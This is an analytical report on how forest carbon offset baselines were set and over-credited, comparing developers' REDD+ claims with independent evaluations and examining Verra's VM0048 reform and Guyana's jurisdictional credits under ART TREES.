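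Suppose a project protects 100,000 hectares of forest, and its reference area has been losing 1 per cent of its forest a year. The developer forecasts a loss of 1,000 hectares a year. The project actually loses 200, so it claims to have saved 800. If the forest was so remote that people would have cleared only 300 hectares without the project, it saved 100 and claimed eight times that. The forecast was only about three times too high, but subtracting the 200 hectares lost from both the forecast and the true figure of 300 magnifies the error.

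*Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets* (West, Bomfim and Haya, 2024) examined the four methods that most projects used. Under Verra's VM0006 and VM0009, the developer applied the reference area's rate of loss directly to the project. VM0006 included a discount that lowered the forecast as the project area lost forest, but VM0009 did not. It fitted an S-shaped curve to past clearing. Such a curve begins with exponential growth, so the forecast could climb steeply in a project's first years.

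VM0007 and VM0015, the most popular methods, added a map of where clearing was likely. The developer used software to score every pixel of a reference area for its risk of being cleared, based on features such as the distance to a road, and assigned the forecast clearing to the riskiest pixels first. The project's baseline was the clearing assigned to pixels inside its boundary. Developers were supposed to test a map by checking how well the model reproduced past clearing. *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores of nine projects on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. The best was 11.7 per cent, and three were below 1 per cent.

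The methods also differed in how closely a reference area had to resemble the project. VM0006 and VM0015 generally allowed a difference of 10 per cent in features such as slope and elevation, and VM0007 allowed 20 per cent. VM0009 set no numerical limit. Using VM0009, the developer of project 934 in the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) chose a reference area about 650 kilometres away that apparently had more people and was closer to major markets.

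### Comparing projects with forests that had none

Carbon companies choose project sites for their own reasons, so researchers can't assign projects to forests at random and compare the results. Instead, they compare the chosen forests with similar ones that had no project. This is called a quasi-experimental evaluation.

In matching, researchers divide the project into thousands of pixels or small plots. They pair each with a plot outside any project, in the same country, that had similar forest, terrain, travel time to a town and history of clearing nearby. Then they compare how much forest the two groups lost after the project began.

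A synthetic control is a blend of whole untreated areas. Suppose a project area lost 10, 12 and 14 hectares in the three years before the project started. In the same years, area A lost 20, 24 and 28 hectares and area B lost none. Half of A plus half of B matches the project area's losses exactly. In the next year A loses 40 hectares and B loses 4, so the blend loses 22. If the project area loses 15, the estimated saving is 7 hectares.

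Both methods observe the controls during the same years as the project. If the price of beef falls, farmers clear less forest in the control areas too, and the project gets no credit for the drop. A forecast made years earlier can't correct for this. But the controls have to face the same threat of clearing as the project, and researchers can check this only for the features they have data on.

*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) compared projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, the DRC, Tanzania and Zambia with synthetic controls. Discarding poor matches left 26 project sites. The January preprint reported some evidence of reduced deforestation at six of them, none in Africa. Eighteen projects had published enough about their baselines to compare credits. By the developers' own forecasts, these projects could have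 generated up to 89 million credits by 2020. Replacing the developers' baselines with the synthetic controls cut the total to 5.5 million, or 6.2 per cent of the forecast.

The preprint helped the Guardian and other outlets conclude that many carbon offsets were "worthless", according to Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023). *Science* published the final version in August 2023. Its abstract, reprinted in Nature-based Solutions Initiative's *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (2023), makes a narrower claim: most projects did not significantly reduce deforestation, and the others reduced it much less than they claimed. "Worthless" was too strong even for the preprint. In Peru, the projects avoided an average of roughly 690 to 1,270 hectares of clearing a year, depending on how the researchers chose the controls,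 while their baselines averaged 3,661 hectares a year.

Tang and colleagues published a larger study in *Science* in 2025. According to iDiv, the German biodiversity research centre where one of them works, they used synthetic controls on 52 projects in 14 countries, split into 66 units. Twenty-one units lost significantly less forest than their controls and 11 lost more. By the end of 2022, the 48 projects with public credit data had issued up to 228 million credits, of which about 35 million, or roughly 15 per cent, probably represented real reductions. iDiv puts the share of tradable credits backed by real reductions at 13.2 per cent. Companies and individuals had already used 127 million of the credits to offset their own emissions.

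### Four times too much, or eleven?

*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations, including those of West and Tang, covering 44 projects, or 45 per cent of all those producing credits by 2020. Averaged across the evaluations, 36 of the 44 projects reduced deforestation, but the reduction was statistically significant for only 12. The other eight lost more forest than their controls, and the difference was statistically significant for one. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, had claimed less than they achieved.

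Five of these six evaluations came from people who also wrote the synthesis, so the six are not fully independent. Tang's is the exception, and its results go in the same direction.

The synthesis gives two measures of over-crediting. Together, the 44 projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations support (95 per cent confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5), but the average of the projects' individual ratios is 4.1 (2.7 to 7.0). A made-up example with three projects shows how both figures can be correct.

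| Project | Hectares claimed | Hectares saved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Medium | 300 | 50 | 6 |
| Large | 600 | −10 | none |
| All three | 1,000 | 90 | 11.1 |

The large project lost 10 hectares more than its controls, so it has no meaningful ratio and is left out of the average of 4. It stays in the total, where it adds 600 hectares of claims and subtracts 10 hectares of savings. The total also gives big projects more weight. In the real portfolio, the biggest sellers exaggerated the most. When Swinfield and colleagues left out the nine largest issuers, the remaining projects had over-claimed by a factor of about 4.0.

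The 4.1 matters more to a buyer who picks one project at random. The 10.7 better measures what the scheme delivered, since only the total matters for the atmosphere. Because of the gap between the two figures, anyone checking claims with a small staff should begin with the largest ones.

### Where the excess came from

Project 958 protects forest in Peru, and its developer drew the reference area immediately outside the boundary. Neighbouring forests share a climate and a government, but this reference area was easier to reach than the project. The average place in it was 13.8 hours' travel from the nearest town with healthcare, which Swinfield and colleagues use as a stand-in for access to markets, compared with 25.5 hours in the project. The reference area was also only 78 per cent forested at the start of its measurement period, while the project was 95 per cent forested when it began.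 Loggers and farmers clear the land they can reach, so past clearing in the reference area was a poor guide to what would happen in the more remote project. The researchers' matched controls were scattered across Peru and were almost identical to the project in every feature they measured.

The same pattern appeared in the 17 projects that had published maps of their reference areas. In 82 per cent of them, parts of the reference area were easier to reach than any part of the project. The reference areas lost a median of 0.69 per cent of their forest a year, compared with 0.41 per cent for the matched controls. That difference is large, but with only 17 projects it is not statistically significant.

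For the same 17 projects, the median saving was 0.95 per cent of the forest each year in the certified reports and 0.18 per cent in the independent estimate. To explain the difference, the researchers started with their own estimate and replaced its components one at a time with the developers'.

| What the researchers changed | Saving, % of forest a year | Change | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
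| Nothing (independent estimate) | 0.18 | | |
| Used the developers' figures for clearing inside the project | 0.20 | +0.02 | about 2% |
| Replaced the matched controls with the developers' reference areas | 0.64 | +0.44 | 57% |
| Adjusted clearing in the reference areas to the developers' maps | 0.35 | −0.29 | −38% |
| Used the developers' forecasts (the certified claim) | 0.95 | +0.60 | 78% |

The choice of reference area accounts for about 57 per cent of the gap and forward modelling for about 78 per cent. Those add up to more than 100 per cent because the adjustment between them lowers the estimate. The developers' maps recorded less clearing than the public satellite product the researchers used, so they make a reference area look less threatened. The forecast then has to rise further to reach the certified claim.

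The 78 per cent figure is rough because developers rarely reported how much clearing their maps showed in the reference areas. The researchers assumed the same ratio as inside the projects, where the developers' maps recorded 0.58 times as much. Without that adjustment, forecasting accounts for 0.31 points of the gap, or 40 per cent. Either way, both choosing a reference area under greater threat and forecasting that clearing would speed up contributed a lot.

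### Several approved answers for one forest

West and colleagues (2024) calculated seven baselines for each of four real projects, using the four approved methods with different permitted settings. The table gives the total clearing each baseline predicted, in hectares.

| Project | Lowest of the seven | Highest of the seven | Official baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1112, Brazil, to 2018 | 363 | 8,713 | 4,547 |
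| 944, Peru, to 2017 | 3,092 | 77,943 | 26,528 |
| 934, DRC, to 2020 | 11,271 | 60,512 | 66,896 |
| 1396, Colombia, to 2020 | 931 | 3,166 | 8,735 |

On average, the highest baseline for a project was more than 14 times the lowest. In Brazil, most of the spread came from the choice between two algorithms for drawing the risk map, both of them in software that developers commonly used. Twenty-three of the 28 alternatives were lower than the official baseline. For the projects in Colombia and the DRC, all seven were. (The DRC developer did not publish its baseline rate, so the researchers worked it out from the emissions figures.)

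A wide choice of methods produces inflated claims even if nobody falsifies anything. Suppose the true figure is 1,000 hectares and the approved methods give answers from 400 to 2,500. A developer who always picks the highest answer will overestimate on nearly every project, whereas one who picks a method at random will be too high on some and too low on others. An auditor who checks the work against the rules will find no mistake. An AI agreement would have the same problem if it let each company choose how to count FLOP, although no forecast would be involved.

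Swinfield and colleagues found that, for most projects, another approved method, or the same method with different settings, would have given a more realistic estimate. In four projects they tested, the method VM0006 gave results that did not differ significantly from independent estimates. They also note that developers and certification bodies both had a financial interest in more credits being issued.

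It is hard to tell how much of the over-claiming was deliberate. West and colleagues offered three explanations in 2023: developers misjudged the future, baselines stayed fixed for ten years while conditions changed, and some developers inflated the numbers to sell more credits. Honest error explains much of the over-claiming in Brazil, where government action sharply cut deforestation between 2004 and 2012. Baselines drawn from the years before 2004 were bound to be too high. The six countries in the 2023 study had no comparable national fall, so this explanation does not apply there. Honest errors should also go in both directions, but in the 2026 synthesis, 32 of the 42 projects with enough data had over-claimed by a statistically significant margin, and only three projects had claimed too little.

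Developers also know more about a site than the certifier does. West and colleagues argued in 2025 that this favours projects in forests at little risk, where protection is cheap and a baseline that predicts heavy deforestation still brings in credits.

They give one example of a developer who did better, the Suruí project on indigenous land in Brazil, which used local knowledge and a properly tested model. Of the 12 projects that West's group studied in the Brazilian Amazon, it was the only one whose baseline followed the same trend as its synthetic control. Despite its credible baseline, the project later collapsed as illegal miners and ranchers moved in.

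### The objections

Verra reviewed the research behind the Guardian's article in 2023 and called the studies by West's group "patently unreliable". That December, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) asked for the *Science* paper to be retracted or heavily revised, in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. Verra was defending baselines it had approved. Mitchard's co-authors included a member of a Verra advisory group and an employee of Conservation International, a charity with a forest carbon project in Peru. Even so, their arguments are serious, and some are right.

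Both argued that the controls were not comparable with the projects. Project 934 in the DRC is in dense rainforest, but three of the four areas in its synthetic control were in savanna woodland, and the fourth was rainforest more than 600 kilometres away. The whole project lay in a logging concession and was meant to keep that concession from becoming active. None of the control areas lay in a logging concession. West and colleagues had also left out distance to roads, which earlier research had identified as the most important driver of deforestation risk. This is a fair criticism of the control, although the developer's own reference area was also distant, at 650 kilometres from the project.

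The researchers looked for areas with little past clearing because the projects' surroundings had little. Verra argued that developers choose a forest because they can see a danger coming, such as a planned road or cattle ranchers moving in. It said a control matched to the forest's low past clearing would miss that danger and make the project look useless. Verra also objected that each synthetic control consisted of very few areas, between one and six in the 2023 study.

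Mitchard and colleagues then re-ran the analysis. A good synthetic control should closely match the project's deforestation in the years before the project starts. They applied two common tests of this match to 30 sites, and 24 failed at least one. They also removed one filter, which favoured control areas with similar clearing nearby, and the result reversed for seven sites. Project 1566 in Colombia, for example, went from 7,000 hectares less clearing than its control to 2,500 hectares more.

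They also found two calculation errors. West and colleagues had compared real savings with the 89 million credits that developers forecast, when Verra had issued only 65 million. They had also included clearing from before the projects began in the baselines, which made each hectare saved appear to be worth too few credits. Correcting both errors raises the share of genuine credits from 6.1 to 9.8 per cent.

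Verra's last objection was that the studies contradicted each other. A 2022 evaluation led by Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño, which used matching, covered ten of the same projects as the 2023 study. By Verra's count, the two agreed on whether a project had slowed deforestation for only three of the ten. For example, Project 958 seemed to have slowed deforestation when compared with the synthetic control, but not when compared with the matched pixels.

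### How well the objections hold up

The calculation errors make little difference to the conclusion. Even if 9.8 per cent of the credits were genuine, the projects claimed about ten times the savings they achieved.

The instability is a bigger problem, but mainly for judging single projects. One synthetic control can't reliably show whether project 958 succeeded or failed. Across dozens of projects, random errors in the controls partly cancel, so the overall finding holds unless nearly all the controls are wrong in the same direction.

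Developers' forecasts can also be hard to believe even without a control to compare them with. Calyx Global's *The REDD controversy*, a reply to Mitchard from a firm that rates carbon credits, discusses project 1900 in Tanzania. In West's data, past clearing there was 7 hectares a year. Mitchard and colleagues had argued that satellite data could miss four-fifths of the clearing in this kind of forest, so Calyx raised the figure to 35 hectares to allow for this. The project's baseline was 67 hectares a year in 2018 and rose to 547 within about five years.

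Verra called the 2022 matching study "moderately reliable", and Mitchard and colleagues also suggested matching as a better approach. The 2022 study found that 34 of 40 projects had reduced deforestation, and that together they had cut it by 47 per cent in their first five years. But it did not compare those savings with the projects' claims. A project can halve deforestation and still claim far more than it saved. If clearing falls from 0.4 to 0.2 per cent a year and the project's baseline assumed 1 per cent, the project has saved 0.2 per cent of its forest a year and claimed 0.8.

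Four years later, the same lead author made the comparison in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026). The study used improved matching on 36 projects, 23 of which had usable figures for what they claimed. These 23 claimed about 123,000 hectares of avoided deforestation, 3.9 times the study's estimate of 32,000. Two projects accounted for about half of the claimed area, and five claimed less than the study estimated. The claims came from certified monitoring reports, so Verra's complaint about comparisons with early forecasts does not apply.

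They then tested Verra's argument about hidden threats. If developers chose forests facing a threat missing from the data, matching would understate what the projects achieved. Such a threat would be a confounder, meaning something that affects both where projects go and how much forest disappears. The test follows an old argument about smoking, in which the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might cause people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied that smokers had nine times the risk of non-smokers, so a predisposition could explain the difference only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers. They could work out how strong the hidden factor would have to be without identifying it.

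Five of the 23 projects had estimated savings above their claims. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues tested whether a hidden factor that affected both the siting of projects and the clearing of forest could explain the shortfall in the others. They compared its strength with that of accessibility, or travel time to the nearest town, which was the strongest factor they could measure. A hidden factor as strong as accessibility would bring the estimates up to the claims for five more projects, leaving 13 unexplained. A factor twice as strong would leave eight, and one three times as strong would leave six.

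A hidden threat twice as strong as accessibility would explain the discrepancies at most of the 23 projects, and a reader who finds such a threat plausible will find the study less convincing. But Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues know of nobody who has identified one, and the largest discrepancies remain even under the most generous assumption. The projects also tended to be in remote places, which makes a strong hidden threat less likely. The main limit on the result is the sample. Thirty-three of the 36 projects are in the Americas, so the test provides little evidence about Africa, where Mitchard's criticism of the controls was strongest. The result would also change if the hidden threat interacted with the measured factors in complicated ways.

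### Verra's reform

In November 2023 Verra released VM0048, a new method for projects that prevent unplanned deforestation. It drops the reference area, which developers had controlled. Instead, outside companies working with Verra estimate the deforestation expected across a whole country or state, then draw one risk map to divide that loss among all the forest there. If a state is expected to lose 50,000 hectares a year and 2 per cent of that falls inside a project, the project's baseline is 1,000 hectares a year. The developer cannot raise this by choosing different software. The baselines of all the projects in a state cannot add up to more than the state's total, and each baseline lasts six years instead of ten.

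The maps took a long time. Fastmarkets' *Verra delays crucial VM0048 baselines and tight liquidity provides further support* reported in 2025 that none of the 13 maps first planned was final. According to Verra's *May 2026 Newsletter* (2026), Verra published maps that month for Colombia, Cambodia and the Mai Ndombe province of the DRC. Along with Peru and five Brazilian states, that made nine jurisdictions, according to Verra's *REDD projects in many major geographies now able to move ahead*. Tanzania, Kenya and Zambia are harder to map because satellites have trouble with sparse dryland trees. Some of these countries are among the places where researchers disagreed most about the old projects.

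Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026) counted 97 existing projects that must switch to the new method at their first verification after the final map for their area has been out for six months. Some requested verification early enough to avoid switching. Of five Peruvian projects seeking verification in April, only three were going to use the new maps, and none of the four projects in the Brazilian states of Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia was likely to.

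Calyx also tested the new maps on 15 established Brazilian projects and estimated that the projects would receive about 40 per cent fewer credits on average. Some would lose 90 per cent or more, and a few would gain credits. This is an improvement but may not be enough. A project that over-claimed by a factor of 4.1 would still claim about 2.5 times what it saved after a 40 per cent cut. This comparison is rough because the 4.1 comes from a different set of projects.

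Developers still choose the figures for carbon per hectare and monitor their own clearing. The maps assign similar risk to forests in similar locations, even if one is a well-guarded reserve. Developers have long argued that a baseline for a single project can capture such local facts. Freund, Pauly and colleagues (2024), most of whom work for the developer Wildlife Works, make that case in *A novel deforestation risk and baseline allocation model*, while accepting that the market is moving to shared baselines. Their trial of a similar system in the DRC shows how much judgement goes into a risk map. They marked zones of different sizes around past clearings as high-risk. Larger zones caught more of the later clearing but also included much more forest that nobody cleared. No size was clearly correct, so whoever draws the map still decides which projects get the credits.

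VM0048 still relies on a forecast, based on average deforestation in the recent past. (Calyx gives the reference period as ten years, and Swinfield and colleagues as five or six.) If deforestation is already falling, the average will be too high. *Uncertainties in deforestation emission baseline methodologies and implications for carbon markets* (Teo, Tan and colleagues, 2023) tested commonly used forecasting methods on 2,794 countries and regions. In the median jurisdiction, the typical forecast missed actual deforestation by 78 per cent. Models that included causes of deforestation were more accurate than simple averages. Verra's use of an average gives developers less room to manipulate the result, but it makes the forecast less accurate.

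Swinfield, Guizar-Coutiño and their colleagues propose replacing forecasts with baselines set afterwards, based on what happened in matched forests without a project. This would not delay developers' credits, since Verra already issues them after the forest is measured. Verra accepts the idea in principle, and uses synthetic controls in a newer method for managed forests. But as West and colleagues pointed out in 2023, a long-running project might run out of suitable control forests, or someone might deliberately damage the controls to make a project look better. Developers could also no longer predict their income, because a project's credits would depend partly on how much forest other people cleared elsewhere.

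## Can a government choose a flattering baseline for its own forests?

A government that reports on all its forests can't compare them with a more threatened patch elsewhere, as private developers did. But it can choose which past years to average, whether to add an allowance for future clearing, and when to join a scheme. Each choice can shift its reference level by millions of tonnes without any change in the forest.

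### Three ways to set the level

The simplest reference level is an average of past emissions. Outsiders can check it against old satellite images, but it favours countries that used to clear a lot of forest. A country that was losing 1 per cent of its forest a year can halve the loss and sell credits for the difference, while one that was losing 0.05 per cent has almost no loss left to reduce.

A rolling average moves the reference years forward as time passes. Brazil's Amazon Fund, which raises donations based on falling deforestation, uses a ten-year average as its baseline and updates it every five years. According to Brazil's official satellite figures, clearing in the Amazon averaged about 19,600 square kilometres a year in 1996–2005 and 16,500 in 2001–2010. The update therefore lowered the baseline, but clearing had already dropped to about 7,000 square kilometres by 2010, less than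 half the new baseline.

Updating the baseline stops a country from indefinitely collecting payments based on an old, high one, but it also gives the country a reason to hold back, because doing well now means a tougher target later. *Jurisdictional Reward Funds for Tropical Forest Conservation and Restoration* (Banerjee, Franks and colleagues, 2026) calls this the ratchet effect.

The third option is to add expected future clearing to the historical average. Negotiators were already discussing this in 2009, when *On fair, effective and efficient REDD mechanism design* described a "Development Adjustment Factor" for countries that had cleared little so far and expected to clear more. In *A comparison of baseline methodologies for 'Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and Degradation'*, Huettner, Leemans and colleagues (2009) compared three historical methods with a model of future land use.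 The model gave the best environmental results, but many developing countries lacked the data and skills to run it. Huettner and colleagues recommended letting each country pick the method that suited its capacity.

Freedom to pick a method also let project developers inflate their claims. *Questioning emissions-based approaches for the definition of REDD+ deforestation baselines* gives the same warning about governments. A country with little past clearing earns more if it can show that clearing will rise, and the possible forecasts differ so widely that nobody can say which is right.

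### One country, several reference levels

Guyana has about 18 million hectares of forest and has cleared very little of it. Its latest reference level went through UN technical assessment in 2025, and the UNFCCC published the experts' report that November.

Guyana first proposed a baseline of 141.9 million tonnes a year. It had added the CO2 that its forests absorb to the CO2 that clearing releases, when the two should have opposite signs. The UN experts pointed this out, along with an assumption that cleared soil loses all its carbon at once. Guyana then submitted 32.7 million tonnes for emissions and a separate figure for absorption. The UN process has no power to reject a number, but in this case its review led Guyana to correct a very large mistake.

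It did not remove the adjustment. Guyana's emissions from deforestation and degradation averaged 11.0 million tonnes a year in 2018–2022. The other 21.7 million tonnes, two-thirds of the reference level, are an allowance for "national circumstances" equal to 0.1 per cent of all the carbon in the forest. Guyana argued that a growing population, new infrastructure and rising prices for gold and timber were putting more pressure on the forest. It justified the size of the allowance, which it called conservative, by citing 2012, when the gold price peaked and the country lost 0.079 per cent of its forest.

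That is hard to accept, because the allowance comes on top of the historical average. An allowance of 0.1 per cent of the forest is about 18,000 hectares a year. Guyana cleared roughly 14,000 hectares in the gold-rush year of 2012, and about 8,000 a year over the period used for the average. The reference level therefore assumes about 26,000 hectares a year, nearly twice the clearing in 2012. The experts commended Guyana for explaining the adjustment in more detail. They made five suggestions for improvement, on subjects such as wood density and the placing of field plots, but none about the adjustment.

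Guyana's previous UN level, submitted in 2014, was 46.3 million tonnes a year, with 2001–2012 as the reference period. We can't learn much about the effect of the choice of years from the drop to 32.7 million, because Guyana also changed the activities, carbon pools and gases it counted, and the earlier figure blended its own rate of loss with a much higher global one. The effect of the years is easier to see in the records of a carbon-credit programme that Guyana joined.

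### The 33.5 million credits

The Architecture for REDD+ Transactions (ART) issues carbon credits to governments under a standard called TREES. Its first credits went to Guyana on 1 December 2022, according to Winrock International's *ART Issues World's First Jurisdictional Forestry Carbon Credits to Guyana* (2022). Norway had already been paying the country to keep its forest, under a separate agreement.

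TREES normally sets the baseline, which it calls a crediting level, at average emissions over the five years before crediting starts. But "high forest, low deforestation" (HFLD) countries may add to this 0.05 per cent of their forest's carbon stock each year, multiplied by a score between zero and one that reflects how much forest they have and how slowly they are losing it. For Guyana, 0.05 per cent of the stock in its UN submission would be about 10.8 million tonnes a year. The score and a narrower count of the carbon reduce the adjustment to about 6.9 million.

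The crediting level for 2016–2020 was 22,567,317 tonnes a year, according to the *TREES Validation Report* (2022) by Aster Global, the American firm that audited the programme. The firm's *TREES Verification Opinion* (2022) gives the reductions and credits for each year. Guyana's actual emissions are the crediting level minus the reductions.

| Year | Emissions | Crediting level minus emissions | Held back for uncertainty and reversals | Credits issued |
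|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 12.95 | 9.62 | 1.75 | 7.87 |
| 2017 | 13.27 | 9.30 | 1.70 | 7.60 |
| 2018 | 13.70 | 8.87 | 1.62 | 7.25 |
| 2019 | 17.09 | 5.48 | 1.00 | 4.48 |
| 2020 | 14.90 | 7.67 | 1.40 | 6.27 |
| Total | 71.90 | 40.93 | 7.46 | 33.47 |

(All figures are in millions of tonnes of CO2 equivalent.)

In the trade publication Carbon Pulse that December, Streck, Koenig and colleagues, a group of 16 carbon-market specialists, calculated how many of Guyana's credits came from the adjustment. Reductions measured against the country's own past emissions accounted for 5.3 million credits, and the adjustment accounted for the other 28.2 million, or 84 per cent of the total.

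Their figures also imply the historical average before the adjustment. Each tonne in the third column produced about 0.82 credits, so 5.3 million credits correspond to about 6.5 million tonnes, or 1.3 million a year. Adding that to average emissions of 14.4 million gives a historical average of about 15.7 million tonnes for 2011–2015. The adjustment raised this baseline by 44 per cent and multiplied the credits by more than six. Changes to project baselines had the same disproportionate effect on credits.

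In 2019 Guyana's emissions were about 9 per cent above the historical average, and it still received nearly 4.5 million credits for that year. TREES reduces an HFLD country's credits for rising emissions only once those emissions are at least 15 per cent above the average.

The choice of reference period can determine whether a country's emissions appear to rise or fall. Guyana's emissions averaged 13.3 million tonnes in 2016–2018 and 16.0 million in 2019–2020. If Guyana had emitted 14.4 million tonnes the following year, that would have been a rise of 1.1 million from the first average but a fall of 1.6 million from the second. TREES has an advantage over the UN rules because it fixes the five reference years, so governments can't choose them. With the newer reference years, Guyana's crediting level for 2021–2025 fell by 1.5 million tonnes a year, to 21,037,534, according to a *TREES Validation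 Report* (2023).

### What the auditors checked

Aster Global spent six days in Guyana in April 2022. Its staff had Guyanese crews remeasure sample plots, spot-checked the maps of forest change, and met officials and seven indigenous communities. ART required any error above 1 per cent of the claimed reductions to be corrected. This is demanding for a published audit of a government's environmental figures.

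Nobody had to check whether the extra clearing would have happened. Under TREES, the credits count as "automatically additional" if the country's HFLD score passes a threshold, according to Aster Global's *TREES Verification Report*. The auditors confirmed that Guyana had applied the formula correctly. The formula uses no information about roads, mines or farms in Guyana beyond the clearing that has already taken place.

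Outsiders also had trouble following the calculation. Rainforest Foundation UK (2023), a charity critical of forest carbon markets, complained that the monitoring report on ART's registry referred to a workbook with the detailed adjustment but did not include the workbook. Streck and colleagues could still work out the split from other registry documents.

The oil company Hess, which had exploration concessions in Guyana, agreed to buy 37.5 million current and future credits for $750 million, or $20 each. It called them "permanent and additional" and counted them towards its net zero target. If only 16 per cent of them represent cuts below Guyana's historical average, Hess is paying about $126 for each tonne cut. That could be a reasonable price for protecting a rainforest, but the credits would be a poor basis for claiming to have cancelled 37.5 million tonnes of emissions.

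Guyana received 9,085,923 credits for 2023, more than for any year of the first period, according to Newsroom's *Guyana secures new milestone* (2026). Airlines can use the credits to meet their obligations under CORSIA, the UN aviation body's offsetting scheme.

### Should a country earn credits for forest it never cleared?

If the baseline is a historical average, a country that cleared heavily and then slowed down gets paid, while one that never started clearing gets very little. This could even tempt a country to clear forest so that it can be paid later for slowing down. Paltseva, Funk and colleagues (2023) make this case in *Justification for High Forest, Low Deforestation Crediting*, written for the Environmental Defense Fund and three other environmental organisations. They also argue that keeping deforestation low takes continuing work. Indigenous communities patrol their borders,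 and governments limit logging and create protected areas, activities for which other countries earn credits.

They also think the danger is real. As countries develop, forest loss typically speeds up before it levels off. High gold prices after the financial crisis of the late 2000s brought miners into remote parts of Guyana and Suriname. About 20 per cent of the world's intact tropical forest already lies inside mining, oil or gas concessions. Six countries, including Colombia, Cambodia and Zambia, lost their HFLD status between 2010 and 2019. Those losses of status are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because a country qualifies only if it loses forest more slowly than the world average, and that average fell from 0.296 to 0.263 per cent a year. A country losing a steady 0.28 per cent a year would have lost its status without clearing forest any faster.

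Streck and colleagues want the payments to Guyana to continue, but from donors and companies that don't claim the credits as offsets. An offset makes up for a tonne of an oil company's emissions only if someone else really emitted a tonne less. They work through a case in which Guyana's emissions run 20 per cent above the historical average for five years. The country would emit an extra 15.7 million tonnes and still receive 8.5 million credits after TREES had applied its penalty.

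The disagreement is about how precise a counterfactual has to be. A donor who wants to reward conservation needs only a rough idea of the threat, but an offset needs an exact number of tonnes. Evidence that low-deforestation countries generally face rising pressure supports the donor's payment, but it does not establish that Guyana would have emitted 6.9 million more tonnes in each of the five years. Modelling of neighbouring areas shows how much deforestation depends on local policy. In French Guiana and the Brazilian state of Amapá, forecast deforestation barely changed between low and high gold prices, because the authorities there had been fighting illegal mining.

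### The Integrity Council's decision

The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM) sets quality criteria for carbon credits and lets credits that meet them carry its label. It had already approved the ordinary TREES method, which uses a plain historical average as its baseline. In 2026 it decided that the HFLD method did not yet qualify, and explained why in *Observations in Relation to Category Assessment Jurisdictional REDD+* (2026).

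The council accepted that past emissions may be a poor guide to the future of these forests. It cited a 2024 study by Teo and colleagues, who projected that most HFLD areas would lose forest faster in 2020–2038 than their historical baselines imply, and who judged the adjusted levels very conservative for the areas at highest risk. The council also argued that most governments applying to ART have already received money for forest protection, and that emissions could rise if that money stopped.

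But it would not accept a formula alone as evidence of a threat. Each government would have to provide independent evidence that emissions in its own forests are likely to rise, and auditors would have to confirm that the expected increase is similar to the adjustment.

The council also found a contradiction in the rules on reversals. A government's contribution to the reversal buffer starts at 25 per cent, but HFLD countries get an automatic discount because their emissions have been steady, yet they earn the adjustment on the assumption that their forests are in growing danger. Guyana's rate came down to 5 per cent, so it set aside 2.0 million credits instead of the 10.2 million required at the full rate. The council told ART to replace the discount, and to have losses monitored and compensated for at least 20 years from the start of crediting.

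The council's third concern was measurement. It cited the UN experts' 2025 report on Guyana as a sign that ART's audits might not catch overestimates. The UN review has no power of its own, but here it supplied evidence to a body that could withhold something valuable. Auditors will have to compare a country's carbon figures with credible outside sources and publish the results.

The council left the 15 per cent threshold for penalties unchanged. It said that forest emissions naturally rise and fall, and that a persistent increase just below the threshold was unlikely. Some of those involved in the assessment disagreed with the remedies. ART can revise the method and resubmit it, and meanwhile it can keep issuing HFLD credits without the council's label.

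Requiring evidence of a threat is clearly better than assuming one, but it gives governments a new reason to make their forests look threatened. A government can create the evidence itself by granting a mining concession or planning a road through the forest. Several groups told the council that oil companies had bought credits from HFLD jurisdictions that had recently granted those companies exploration concessions. The council replied that its rules cover how programmes issue credits, not who buys them.

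### Joining when the numbers look good

Even when nobody can adjust the baseline, governments can still choose whether to take part. They often know more than the buyers about where deforestation is heading. If the governments that expect it to fall anyway are the most eager to join, the scheme will pay for reductions that would have happened without it. Economists call this adverse selection, and insurers face it when the people most likely to fall ill are the most eager to buy cover.

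Three hypothetical countries each lost 100,000 hectares of forest a year in the past. The scheme would lead each of them to save 10,000 hectares, but other forces are also pushing their losses up or down.

| Thousands of hectares a year | A | B | C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Loss without the scheme | 70 | 100 | 130 | 300 |
| Loss with the scheme | 60 | 90 | 120 | 270 |
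| Reduction against the baseline | 40 | 10 | −20 | 30 |
| Real saving | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

If all three countries join and the scheme subtracts C's increase, the large errors in the figures for A and C cancel out and the total is right. But C has no reason to join, since it would do the work and earn nothing. Without C, the scheme credits 50 for a real saving of 20. If only A joins, it credits 40 for a real saving of 10. The errors no longer cancel out because each country chooses whether to join.

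This also weakens the case for the plain historical average. ICVCM reasons that a government is responsible for any fall below its past emissions because the causes, which it says include commodity prices, are in principle within its control. But no forest country controls the price of gold or beef, and Guyana blamed gold for its losses in 2012.

A 2026 study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences tested how far governments could take advantage of this. Buyers had by then committed more than $3 billion to credits under TREES. Using satellite data on forest change for every eligible jurisdiction worldwide, the study compared what the existing baseline rules would have predicted with what happened. Two simple measures predicted more than 30 per cent of the baseline errors. Governments that used them to decide whether to join could generate millions of credits without any new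 policy, while those with rising deforestation had a reason to stay out.

The researchers found no systematic evidence that governments had chosen flattering baselines so far. But in about half of the jurisdictions that had joined, deforestation rose significantly for a short time just before crediting began. The researchers suspect that landowners expected new restrictions and cleared land early.

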